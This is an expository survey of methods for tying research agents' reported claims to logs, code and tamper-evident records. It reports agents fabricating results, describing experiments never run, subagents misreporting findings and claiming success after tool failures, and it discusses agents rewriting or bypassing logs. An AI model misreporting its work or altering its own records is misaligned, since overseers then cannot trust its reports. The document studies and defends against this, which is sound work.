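# Tying research agents' claims to executed code, logs and reproducible artifacts

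## What a research agent reports and what its records contain

A research agent is a system built on a large language model that chooses and carries out research steps, such as writing code, running experiments and writing the report. In the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any such system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research. The term therefore covers both a tool that only proposes hypotheses and one that starts with an idea and produces a finished paper.

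A research agent's paper does not always match the work the agent did. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 follow-ups to existing science papers. An automated judge failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the paper described work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. One remedy is to attach an evidence link to each claim, which is a machine-readable pointer to the supporting artifact (code, configuration, data, log, result file or figure). A second party can then inspect the raw output and rerun the code. How much a checker can catch with these links depends first on how agents write their papers and what they leave on disk.

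### From task to manuscript

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of The AI Scientist, a system built by Sakana AI and university partners that takes research from idea to paper. In the simpler version, a person supplies a training script, and a language model proposes an idea and plans up to five experiments. A coding assistant edits the script for each experiment. If a run crashes, the assistant receives the error log and can try up to four more times. After each experiment, the model receives the results and writes notes on them in an "experimental journal". After the last experiment, it fills in a blank conference template section by section. It writes the Results section by analysing the journal, summarising the findings and inserting the figures.

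The second version drops the human-written script and searches a tree of experiments in parallel. Each node holds a script, the plan behind it, any error trace, the runtime, the metrics, a plotting script, the paths to the figures, comments from other models and a final status of buggy or not buggy. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising node to continue the search from. The whole process takes several hours, sometimes more than fifteen. By the end, the disk holds far more results than a paper can report, many of them from branches the system abandoned.

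So a number passes through a language model at least once, and twice in the simpler version, between the program's output and the report. The model doesn't compute the number. It writes "87.3" the same way it writes the words around it, by predicting each piece of text from the text before it. If the right figure is in the notes, the model will usually copy it, but this isn't guaranteed. If a later run changes the result, the sentence doesn't update automatically the way a spreadsheet formula would.

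*The AI Scientist* (2024), the first paper on the system, reports a check of one generated manuscript against the logs. The numbers in the main table were correct, with long decimals properly rounded to three places. The agent had no way of knowing which graphics processors the experiments used, but the surrounding text named V100s when they had run on H100s. It also gave a PyTorch version that the agent had not looked up. On one dataset, the manuscript described a change in score from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower scores are better.

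In other cases, the results themselves were invented. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) quotes a generated paper that credits its results to hyperparameter optimisation (a search over training settings) that never took place. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes reports with realistic-looking numbers that did not match the experiment. Its authors speculate that the problem arose in the writing phase, when the system scored drafts by conference-review criteria and kept the best one. *MLR-Bench* (2025) also reports papers that claim methods missing from the code, such as reinforcement learning. Checking along the way can help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the evaluators found five cases of subagents misreporting results to the agent that coordinated them. That agent had been instructed to double-check, and it caught all five before the final draft.

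Some systems avoid retyping numbers. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes one that fills its result tables from a registry of values from its runs. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, note that agents often insert computed values through LaTeX macros, named placeholders that the typesetting program replaces with a value. A macro ensures that the printed number matches the computed one, but the model still writes the surrounding words and can put a correct number into a false sentence.

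### One figure, traced back

Suppose an agent trains a classifier to sort product reviews into positive and negative, and writes in its paper, "our method reaches 87.3%". That claim depends on seven links.

| Link | In the example | What goes if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Table cell | Row "ours", column "test accuracy", caption naming the review dataset | The reader cannot tell which metric, dataset or model the figure belongs to |
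| Result file | `run_14/metrics.json`, containing `test_accuracy: 0.8731` | Nobody can tell a computed figure from an invented one |
| Log line | The line that run 14 printed after scoring 10,000 test reviews, 8,731 of them correctly | The result file could have come from anywhere, including a script that merely writes the number |
| Command and random seed | `python train.py --lr 2e-5 --seed 3` | The settings are guesswork, and a new run starts from other random weights and ends at another score |
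| Code version | The saved state of `train.py` at the moment of run 14 | The agent may have edited the file since, so the surviving code may implement a different method |
| Data version | A snapshot of the reviews and of their division into training and test sets | A cleaned or reshuffled dataset changes the score with no change in the code |
| Software environment | Library versions and type of processor | The code may not run at all, or may give slightly different numbers |

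A gap in this chain does not prove misconduct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled numbers from agents' papers by hand and marked a value "not found" if it had no source in the files, but they warn that the agent may have computed it and never saved it. They did not count the agent's own prose or code as evidence, because a number typed into a script is not a measurement.

Human researchers lose the same links. Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, describe an author who, like his co-workers, had forgotten the settings behind a published picture and got only ugly results when he tried to recreate it. The story merges two true incidents. Buckheit and Donoho also once worked an 18-hour day on about 30 figures, printed a few hundred sheets, and could not tell the next morning which were the final versions. An agent that has searched a tree of experiments is in much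 the same position, but with more outputs to sort through.

The records available for inspection vary by agent. Lee and colleagues ask the agent for a paper, the code and the execution logs, and tell it beforehand that the numbers in the paper must trace to a log entry. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) compares the records left by two other systems. Kosmos supplied 50 separate capsules with executed notebooks, transcripts and generated files, whereas a general coding agent kept its logs, code, data, model outputs and figures together in one growing directory. The agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* wrote a single script to reproduce every result and left it in what its evaluators called a sprawling set of folders.

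### Rerun and replication

A rerun executes the same code on the same data to check whether it produces the same value. With seed 3 and the original environment, run 14 should again classify 8,731 reviews correctly. The count may differ by a few because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A replication tests the same conclusion with new data, new random seeds or an independent implementation, so its accuracy need not be exactly 87.3%.

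A reported score can be reproducible and still not support the claim based on it. Suppose an agent reports 87.3% and every rerun with the same seed returns that score, but five new seeds give scores between 84.9% and 86.8%. The agent reported its run accurately, but the run was lucky. If a rival method averages 86.5%, the claim to have beaten it no longer holds, even though every number in the paper is correct.

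Disciplines use "reproducible" and "replicable" in contradictory ways, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report defines "reproducibility" as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, where near bitwise agreement can often be expected, and "replicability" as consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. Rerunning an experiment on the same data with a new seed fits neither definition neatly. The AI Scientist does this with "replication nodes", which change only the seed so that the system can report a mean and a standard deviation. These reruns count as replication because the result may change, but they are its weakest form because they all share the same bugs and test set.

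### From pushbutton figures to provenance records

Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout recall that in the mid-1980s, researchers in their Stanford geophysics laboratory could seldom reproduce their own computations without a struggle a few months after a project ended. *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning* (Claerbout and Karrenbach, 1992) describes documents in which each figure caption has a button that recalculates the figure from its data, parameters and programs. To test a document, a person deleted every figure marked as reproducible, searched for any that remained, rebuilt them all and checked that the figures matched the originals. Claerbout and Karrenbach wrote that the test needed no expert and that "a clerk can do it". In one progress report, somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations were reproducible in this sense.

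Buckheit and Donoho condensed Claerbout's view into the slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software environment together with the instructions that generated the figures. Computational notebooks such as Jupyter later put text, code and output in one file, but the output may not match the code. A user can run the pieces of code out of order, or edit one after running it and leave the old output in place.

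*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general vocabulary for recording where things come from. It has three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened and may be a person, an organisation or a running program, so the term is broader than "research agent". In the classifier example, run 14 is an activity that used `train.py` and the reviews and generated `metrics.json`. The research agent carried out the run on behalf of whoever set the task, and the table cell derives from `metrics.json`.

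Derivation is a stronger relation than use. In the standard's example, a painter mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. The same distinction separates a trace from provenance. A trace is the time-ordered record of what the agent did, including its commands, tool calls, outputs and edits. Suppose a trace shows that the agent read the metrics of run 9, then those of run 14, and then wrote the results table. The agent used both files, but the 87.3% came from one of them, and provenance records which one. An auditor can sometimes work this out from a full trace, but the standard does not specify when a derivation holds, so a person or a program has to assert it.

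Machine-learning researchers now use experiment trackers for much of their record-keeping. MLflow, for instance, stores the settings, metrics and output files of each run, and DVC keeps versions of datasets alongside versions of the code. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, find that these tools, PROV records and agents' logs all record what the system ran, but none stores a clear link between a claim in the report and the evidence for it. For example, a tracker would store the seed and score of run 14 without linking them to the sentence in the report that relies on them.

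### Five questions to ask of a reported result

A reader can ask five questions about the claim "our method reaches 87.3%", and each takes more evidence to answer than the one before.

1. Is the value in the record? Some result file or log should contain a number that rounds to 87.3%. If no run produced one, the figure is a fabrication.
2. Does it come from the run the text names? The value 0.8731 may be in the files as the score of the rival method, or as the accuracy on the reviews set aside for tuning. That is misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think the reader of an agent's report should ask "which run produced it?" before anything else.
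3. Does the run give it again? A rerun answers this, provided that the command, code, data and environment have all survived.
4. Does the run measure what the text says? The script may score reviews that were also in the training set, or leave out the component after which the paper names its method. Agreement between the method on the page and the method in the code is method-code alignment, and a rerun does not test it: a faulty script repeats its fault exactly.
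5. Were the reported runs chosen fairly, and does the conclusion follow? If the agent trained forty variants and reported the best without saying so, the figure is genuine and misleading. This is post-hoc selection, the choice of runs, datasets or metrics after seeing the results.

A program can answer the first question by searching files, and the second if something ties each value to its run. Answering the third takes computing time. For the fourth, someone has to read the code alongside the paper, and for the fifth they also need the runs that the paper leaves out. Buckheit and Donoho had met the later questions when supervising students. When a student reports that an idea does not work, the fault may lie in the idea, the implementation, the parameters or the way the result is displayed, and they thought a professor could not tell which without entering the student's computing environment.

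A claim that passes the earlier questions may still fail the later ones. *The AI Scientist* reports that the table behind its "3.3% improvement" matched the logs, so the numbers pass the first two questions. The sentence calling the change an improvement fails the fifth, as anyone who knows that lower values are better can see. Outsiders often cannot work through the questions in order. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% come with released code but only 38% with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, so outsiders can check the fourth question for most of the systems but the third for only a minority.

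## Systems that link each claim to its evidence while the report is written

Several research agents now record the sources of claims while writing the report. They differ mainly in what a program checks about the link between a claim and its source. The loosest designs require only that the link lead somewhere, and leave the reader to open it and judge whether the source supports the claim. Stricter designs compare the number in the text with the number at the source, limit which records can serve as sources, or recompute the comparison a sentence makes.

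### Links for a reader to follow

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system of this kind. A person supplies an annotated dataset, and the program guides ChatGPT through 17 steps, from exploring the data to writing the paper section by section. Each step is a new conversation in which the model receives only the earlier products it needs for that step, so the program can trace where the model got a number. The model writes the analysis code, but data-to-paper runs it and keeps the output files.

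In the linked version of a manuscript, every number links to an appendix with the formula behind it, then to the table that supplied the values, the output file, and the lines of code that produced the file. The formula matters because many numbers in a paper don't appear in any log. For example, if an agent writes that its classifier "cuts errors by 30%", a reader can use the formula to see which two error rates it compared.

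Ifargan and colleagues checked the system's papers by hand. The system wrote ten papers on two public datasets with no set goal, taking about an hour for each, and two contained serious mistakes. The team then gave it the goals and data of two published studies. The first was about whether a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit had affected treatment. All ten runs repeated the analysis correctly, but two papers misinterpreted the results. The second compared several machine-learning models that predict how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. The system failed in 90% of runs with the full goal and in 10–20% when the team asked for fewer models. Two or three one-sentence comments from a person, usually on the code, were enough to get accurate papers even for the full goal.

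Links of this kind would not have exposed most of these errors. The tables matched the analysis in all ten open-goal papers, but one of the two bad papers rested on a faulty analysis, and the other drew conclusions that a correct analysis did not support. Every hyperlink in such a paper can work, because a link only shows which code produced a number. The reader still has to decide whether that was the right code and what the number means.

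Kosmos, released in 2025, extends links from numbers to prose by citing either code that it ran or a published paper for every statement in its reports, including statements such as a proposed biological mechanism. These links are less exact than links for numbers. A citation to code can lead to a whole notebook, where the reader has to find the relevant output and judge whether it supports the statement. Independent scientists rated about four-fifths of Kosmos's statements as accurate, so a cited statement can still be wrong.

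### Claims checked against a log

ScientistOne, a system from Google Cloud, checks the links between a paper's claims and their evidence before it releases the paper. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to trace to a source through a recorded chain. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) splits this into completeness, where every claim has a chain, and correctness, where the chain supports the claim. The standard covers four types of claim, but ScientistOne's final check, the Claim Verifier, tests most of them less strictly than the standard requires.

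| Claim type | Example | Evidence the standard requires | What the Claim Verifier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Smith et al. showed X" | The work exists in a scholarly database, and its content fits the description | The entry is in the bibliography, and a language model judges that the abstract supports the sentence |
| Numerical | "Our method reaches 87.3%" | A recorded output, such as a log line | The number roughly matches the number at the cited place |
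| Methodological | "We use a three-layer network" | The code that implements the method | The wording overlaps with the cited part of the experimental log |
| Conclusion | "Our method beats the baseline by 5%" | Supporting claims, joined by reasoning that a reader can verify | No separate rule |

ScientistOne first collects its references from a scholarly database instead of relying on the model's memory. Agents then develop solutions in parallel branches, and a program called the evaluator scores each solution on the task. The system picks the best valid run, tests which of its parts matter, and then writes the paper in five steps.

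1. Conceive. A language model reads the literature brief, the experimental log, the scores, the code and the abstracts of the starting papers. It writes a plain-text version of the paper's argument and tags each factual claim with a source, such as a line of the log or an entry in the score file.
2. Ground. Fixed rules, with no language model involved, test the tags. The reported score must match the score of the best run, and every file that a tag names must exist. Each baseline (a result that the paper compares itself with) must come from the brief or carry the label "estimated". Each claim then counts as supported, partly supported or unsupported.
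3. Critic. A model looks for problems that fixed rules miss, such as contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons.
4. Resolve. A model rewrites the text to fix the problems from the previous two steps, and drops or softens claims without support. Ground, Critic and Resolve run for at most two rounds. If too few claims have support by then, the system abandons the paper.
5. Compose. The system turns the text into LaTeX one section at a time, and commits each sentence with a number or a citation to a source as it writes it.

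Writing the draft can introduce new errors because the model rephrases what the earlier steps approved. The Claim Verifier therefore checks each claim in the LaTeX draft and drops any without a usable source. A final pass rewrites the sentences that failed this check. Meng and colleagues write that this pass also removes claims it cannot support, while Meng and Pfister describe it as restating them more cautiously. The same pass strips the source tags, so a reader who has only the finished paper cannot trace its claims to their sources.

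The weakest of these tests compares the paper's description of its methods with an experimental log. According to Meng and colleagues' appendix, the agent that develops the solution keeps this log itself. If the agent logs an idea that it never implements, the paper can agree with the log and still misdescribe the code. In one of 15 papers, ScientistOne claimed a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Vague praise also goes undetected. Meng and colleagues attribute some of the system's low scores from an automated reviewer to phrases such as "near-optimal", which can't be disproved by any single number.

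Meng and colleagues evaluated the check on numbers separately. Across the 15 papers, the program extracted 639 numerical claims, and 627 (98.1%) matched the log line the writer cited. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. For example, the program read the "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor as an experimental result. The team found at most two to four real mismatches when checking by hand.

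A match, however, only requires the two numbers to be within 5% of each other, so a reported 87.3 matches any logged value from about 83 to about 92. In the earlier classifier example, the program would accept even the rival method's 86.5% as the source of "87.3%". Differences between methods are often this small. On one of ScientistOne's tasks, a cloud-networking problem, its best solution cost 618 and the best human one 626, a gap of 1.3%. The verifier also checks up to three lines above and below the cited line, which may contain a neighbouring result.

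The Ground step separately compares the paper's main score with the best run, so the loose tolerance mostly affects the other numbers. For those, the 98.1% means only that a similar number appears near the cited location, not that the writer cited the right run or copied the value correctly.

It also matters who writes the log. The tags in this measurement point to a file called `experimental_log.md`. Meng and Pfister describe a read-only record compiled from the evaluator's raw outputs, which would be good evidence. If the file is instead the agent's own log, a match shows only that the paper matches the agent's notes.

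### Values that only a tool can create

DREAMS, a University of Michigan system that runs materials simulations, does not let the agent write its own evidence. The university's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes the mechanism that prevents this as still in development and not part of the published DREAMS paper. Early versions of the system made up final results and input values, did arithmetic without a tool, reused outdated results, and reported success after a tool had reported failure.

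In the current design, only a tool call can create an artifact. When a simulation finishes, the system stores the result with the tool's name, its settings and references to the earlier results it used. The system then gives the agent an identifier, which is the only way to cite that result later. The agent must also give a reason for every setting and name the study that the call belongs to, or the tool rejects the call.

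A person marks the settings that have a real effect on the answer as sensitive. Whenever the agent sets one of these, it must cite the earlier result that the value came from. A program then checks that the cited result exists and that the two values are exactly equal. For example, if trial runs show that a simulation needs an energy cutoff of 60, the agent can set the cutoff to 60 and cite that result. The check fails if the agent cites that result but sets the cutoff to 65, or if it cites a made-up identifier.

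Numbers in the final report need references too. To take a number from a raw output file, the agent must use extraction and arithmetic tools that require a snippet of the file as evidence, so it cannot round or calculate on its own. A supervising agent also decides in advance which results the report must include. This makes it harder to omit inconvenient results, a form of post-hoc selection that linking claims to files cannot prevent.

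Two unrelated results can have the same value, so a matching value does not prove that the agent cited the right one. The agent might cite a test of the energy cutoff to justify the density of the simulation's sampling grid. A language model therefore judges whether each source makes sense for the setting it is meant to support. DREAMS tested five models as judges on 145 cases, 62 legitimate and 83 convincing fakes. Claude Fable 5 approved three fakes and flagged one legitimate case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved one fake but flagged ten legitimate cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved seven fakes and flagged eight legitimate cases. DREAMS also used these cases to tune the judge's rules, so the judge may do worse on new kinds of fakes.

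The rule has other gaps. It does not cover a setting that nobody marked as sensitive. And if a simulation tool has a bug, the system stores the wrong result with a complete record of how it was produced.

### Contracts for the experiment

A reported score can come from a real run that did not test the claim it is used to support. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from XCIENTIST, their system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its task was to improve the traffic forecasts of an existing model, Graph WaveNet, by adding corrections to them. The first design did worse, but it had replaced Graph WaveNet altogether, so its score could not show whether adding corrections helps. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections.

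XCIENTIST tries to catch such substitutions with validation contracts. A contract for a stage lists its goal, the input files, the folders where the agent may write, the required outputs and the condition for completion. A worker agent does the work, and a separate validator inspects the resulting files. If something is missing or wrong, the validator sends the work back, up to a set number of times. A written progress summary never counts as proof that a stage is complete.

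The contracts also tie the experiments to the proposed idea, which XCIENTIST stores as a list of components. The code must include a way to switch off or replace each component. The plan must contain exactly one ablation (an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect) per component, which makes a missing ablation easy to detect.

A scheduler decides whether the study is finished. It first scans the project for code that depends on files outside the project folder, since that code may not run elsewhere. It then checks whether a validator has approved the implementation, the main experiments and the ablations, in that order. A partly complete stage does not pass. If the system reaches its iteration limit, it records that as the reason it stopped.

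A contract that requires an experiment does not guarantee that it happens. In a study of memory systems for language-model agents, XCIENTIST's final design raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391. Ablations for some components were unavailable, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the system as a whole. The list of components at least made the missing ablations visible. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the process depends on the validators' judgement and on the choice of comparisons, so a weak validator can approve a poor experiment.

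The written report is checked less strictly than the experiments. An auditing agent searches the project for the functions, settings and file paths named in the report, compares the report's scientific claims with the results and cited papers, and scores the report out of 100. Revision stops once the score exceeds 90 or after three rounds. A report can therefore pass with an error remaining, and Wang and colleagues say that the score does not guarantee that every claim is correct. In their audit of finished work, XCIENTIST had fewer unsupported or uncheckable claims than three other systems, but they did not measure how much of the difference was due to the contracts.

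### Claims as executable tests

Even with good contracts, the claim is still an English sentence, and a person or a model has to decide what would make it false. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, which turns part of that sentence into code. ARATest is built for agent-native research artifacts (ARAs), an existing format that stores a study as linked files that agents can read and update.

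An ARA has one folder for claims and experiment plans, one for code and settings, one for results and logs, and one for the history of the research, including abandoned directions. Each claim's entry gives its statement, when it applies, what would disprove it, its current status and links to the supporting experiments. Tags distinguish human input, model proposals and work that a program executed. These entries help a reader find the evidence, but they don't define a test that a computer can run.

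ARATest adds that test in the form of a declaration. One field selects a common type of claim from a catalogue, such as "A exceeds B on every named dataset" or "A is 4.7 times as fast as B". Another specifies which table cells to compare, which cases count and how precise the match must be. The declaration refers to results by their position in a table, and fixed code reads the values and computes the verdict. For a claim about all of its cases, the test has the form:

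for every case x that satisfies P(x), the relation Q(x, O(R(x))) must hold

P determines which cases the claim covers, R(x) is the recorded evidence for case x, O selects the relevant quantities from that evidence, and Q is the comparison between them. He and colleagues illustrate this with a paper on predicting how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar images. The paper claims that a measure called LCA distance predicts this better than ordinary accuracy does on four named datasets. P limits the test to those four datasets, O selects the two correlations for each, and Q requires the LCA correlation to be higher. On one of the four, the correlations are 0.903 for LCA and 0.275 for accuracy. On a fifth dataset, which the claim explicitly excludes, accuracy has the higher correlation (0.980, against 0.582 for LCA), so without P the test would wrongly reject the claim.

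The verdict is "violated" if any case fails and "holds" if every case passes. If no case fails but the evidence is insufficient to decide at least one, the verdict is "inconclusive". ARATest saves the values behind each violation, so anyone can recompute it without the original files.

ARATest bases its tolerance on the precision of the printed numbers. For example, one published paper states that its method trains 8.4 times faster than a rival, but the training times in its table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of 8.66. A ratio printed as 8.4 should lie between 8.35 and 8.45, so the claim fails the test, and the paper's authors have confirmed the error. The claim would have passed under ScientistOne's 5% tolerance because the two ratios differ by only about 3%. He et al. also varied the tolerance on 24 tables altered to make their claims false. The test caught all 24 at a tolerance of 0.005,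 which suits numbers printed to two decimals, but only six at 0.02.

Most claims do not reach this stage. He and colleagues had an agent write declarations for 243 claims in 33 ARAs. Only 54 (22%) received a declaration that a reviewing model accepted as faithful and that matched the available evidence. Of these, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Most of the remaining 189 claims needed another method, such as a mathematical proof, and the meaning of 49 was unclear. The team designed the catalogue using these claims, so its coverage of new papers may be lower.

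When the declaration is right, the test works well. In one experiment, He and colleagues changed results tables from two papers in ways that made the papers' claims false, which produced 553 errors. ARATest found all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. A language model with the same evidence found 342, and one with a calculator found 319. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counted a miss when a model correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different failed comparison. This accounted for 127 of the 211 misses by the model without a calculator.

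If an agent declares the wrong metric, an easier version of the claim or a test that leaves out a difficult dataset, the verdict can be correct for what the agent declared and still not show whether the original claim holds. In a trial with a smaller catalogue, the reviewing model accepted only 18 of 24 declarations and rejected five of the others because they changed the claim, for instance by turning "8.4 times" into "more than". No human expert reviewed the declarations, so nobody knows how many of the accepted ones a specialist would reject.

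An agent can also use the same declaration to test new results, which it gets by rerunning a paper's released code with fresh random seeds, reordered data or a changed setting. In six tests on code from two peer-reviewed papers, four claims held and two verdicts were inconclusive. One of the inconclusive tests showed that the setting stated in a paper differs from the one in its code, and that using the stated setting changes the measured rate by about four percentage points. The agent may run an experiment incorrectly, so He and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. In a later trial without human review, only seven of 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports.

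### Links made during writing and links added later

An auditor who adds links afterwards usually starts with a number in the paper and searches the files for it. If the files contain many numbers, false matches are likely. Suppose an agent's experiments leave 200 accuracy scores spread at random between 80% and 90%. That range contains 100 values with one decimal place, so an invented score has about an 87% chance of matching at least one of the 200. A genuine score from the wrong run would also match. Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers and found four in which the score came from a different experiment than the submitted code.

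A link made during writing names one run, so a claim is much less likely to match its evidence by chance. If the sentence cites run 14, a score from run 9 does not support it, even if the two scores are equal. The writer can also look at the code while describing the method. In one system in the same audit, the writing agent could not see the solution's logic and often described a different algorithm.

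He and colleagues show what can go wrong when claims are linked to evidence after the work is finished. They want agents to write a declaration as they state each claim, but the ARAs they studied had no declarations, so they added them afterwards. Four of the eight violations came from the artifact, not the original paper. In one, the software that converts papers into ARAs had swapped two column headings, and in two others it had turned cautious statements into absolute ones. The fourth was a claim from the artifact's own analysis that does not appear in the paper.

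Later checking works on any agent that leaves a paper and its code, whereas the test of 639 numbers worked only on ScientistOne, because no other system in the comparison produced the tags. Later checking can also be more independent. An agent that misunderstands an experiment may write a false claim and then cite notes that contain the same misunderstanding. An outside auditor can ignore those notes and check the claim against the raw output, if the agent has kept it.

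Meng and colleagues conclude that systems that build links during writing produce more verifiable papers than those that reconstruct them afterward. Their audit is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because ScientistOne also searches the literature, selects solutions and revises drafts differently from the systems they compared it with. The second version of The AI Scientist, which has no such links, also had no invented references, because it retrieved them from a database before writing. Isolating the effect of the links would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without them.

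## Execution records and packages that a second party can check

An evidence link is only as reliable as the record it leads to, which is why the doubt about who writes ScientistOne's log matters. A second party needs a record that the agent could not have changed to fit the paper, and enough of the surrounding files to interpret it.

### Who writes the log

Suppose the agent in the classifier example writes 89.3% in its paper, although run 14 scored 87.31%. A checking step flags the mismatch for the agent to fix. The agent can make the two files agree by changing either the paper or the log, and it could change the log without intending to deceive anyone.

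The remedy is to have another process write the log. The program that executes the agent's commands can save each command and its raw output where the agent has no write permission. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) adds that this program should record an action before letting it take effect, so that no action of the kinds it covers can happen without an entry. Telling the agent to log its own work does not meet the paper's standard, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry.

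*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that intercepts an agent's tool calls. For each call, it stores the action the model proposed, any rule or person that approved it, the command that ran, its effects, the code versions and the sources the agent had consulted. However, if the agent finds a way to run a command that bypasses the recorder, no entry appears, so Bindschaedler and colleagues promise only that nobody can secretly change what the recorder did capture.

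The storage should also be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Corrections are then added as new entries, and the mistakes stay visible. But whoever administers the storage may still be able to replace the whole file, so there must also be a way to detect changes to the log.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

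| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 13 finished, accuracy 0.8652 | none | `4f1a` |
| 2 | Run 14 finished, accuracy 0.8731 | `4f1a` | `b72c` |
| 3 | Run 15 finished, accuracy 0.8604 | `b72c` | `09de` |

If someone changes the accuracy in entry 2 to 0.8931, that entry's hash becomes, say, `e6d3`. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, `b72c`, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.

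A more careful forger would also put `e6d3` into entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from `09de` and makes the chain consistent again. Only someone with an outside copy of `09de` can tell that the chain is not the original. The forger can also change only entry 3 and keep the chain consistent, since no later entry contains its hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these cases on a simulated log of 10,000 entries. With the chain alone, their verifier caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed those at the last entry. They closed this gap by sealing the log in batches of 100. The recorder builds a Merkle tree from each batch by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. A changed last entry no longer matches its hash in the sealed batch, and proving that an entry belongs to a batch takes about seven hashes instead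 of all 100 entries.

With only the chain and the batches, the verifier missed complete alternative histories. It caught them once the recorder published each batch's root on a public blockchain, where the operator could not change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who already trust the same timestamping service can use that instead of a blockchain.

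Copies of a log held elsewhere protect only the entries written before an attack. An intruder who controls the machine can feed false events to the recorder, which will chain and publish them like any others.

### Signed results for conference papers

Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to require tamper-evident records for all empirical papers. They argue that no existing check connects a number in a paper to the run that produced it. Authors fill in reproducibility checklists themselves. In artifact evaluation, volunteers test the submitted code, which shows that the code can produce results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper. Authors also control their experiment trackers and choose which runs to share. Preregistration fixes the plan but does not show what happened afterwards.

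To show that reviewers can't fill this gap by reading carefully, Keita and Homan print two results tables for the same sentiment-classification task and ask which one is real.

| Model | Experiment A: accuracy | Experiment A: F1 | Experiment B: accuracy | Experiment B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 91.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 93.2 | 93.0 | 76.9 | 74.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
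| Ours | 94.7 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 87.0 |

Both experiments are fake. The exercise illustrates the argument but does not test it, since Keita and Homan did not measure how well reviewers detect invented tables. Experiment B might make a specialist suspicious, because RoBERTa usually beats BERT but scores 6.5 points lower here. Experiment A has no such flaw, and an agent that has read thousands of papers can easily produce a table like it.

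Keita and Homan built K-Veritas to provide nonrepudiation, a computer security term that here means authors cannot later change or deny what their computation produced. An author types `kveritas run` before the usual command. The tool saves the printed output, extracts the metrics, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples processor and memory use every second. It then sends a single hash of all this to an outside service, which signs it with a private key that the author never holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

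Keita and Homan state the guarantee as follows:

Pr[Verify(R\*, σ\*) = 1 and R\* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

R is the record the tool made, R\* is the record someone presents later, and σ\* is its signature. The chance that a false record passes is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two records with the same hash, both of which are practically zero.

This guarantee applies only after the tool has made its record. The tool runs on the author's machine and the service receives only a hash, so the service cannot verify that the readings behind the hash are true. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a modified operating system could supply false readings, and they plan to add hardware-based protection.

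An author could also cheat without touching the operating system, by training a real model and printing a higher score. Keita and Homan reply that faking the computation takes most of the work of real research. This argument is not very convincing, because the computer does that work and the author only has to change one line. The signed package gives better protection because it includes the source code, where a reviewer could find the changed line. However, authors can withhold files, and the package then contains only the hashes of those files.

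K-Veritas also registers every run made with it, including failed ones. If an agent tried forty variants and reported only the best, the record would show all forty runs. Runs made without the tool do not appear in the record.

An honest, complete record proves only that a computation happened. If the classifier's test reviews were also in its training set, K-Veritas would still correctly tie the 87.3% to the experiment, even though the experiment was worthless. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) reports a similar failure in simulated trading between AI buyers and sellers. The experiment was meant to test whether a guardrail improved the outcome, but the groups with and without it also used different offer formats. This made the comparison invalid, even though Zhu and Chang could recompute every figure exactly.

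### What a portable record must hold

To judge whether a computation was the right one, a second party needs the code, the data and the history of the work in a form usable on another computer. Existing formats cover different parts of these needs.

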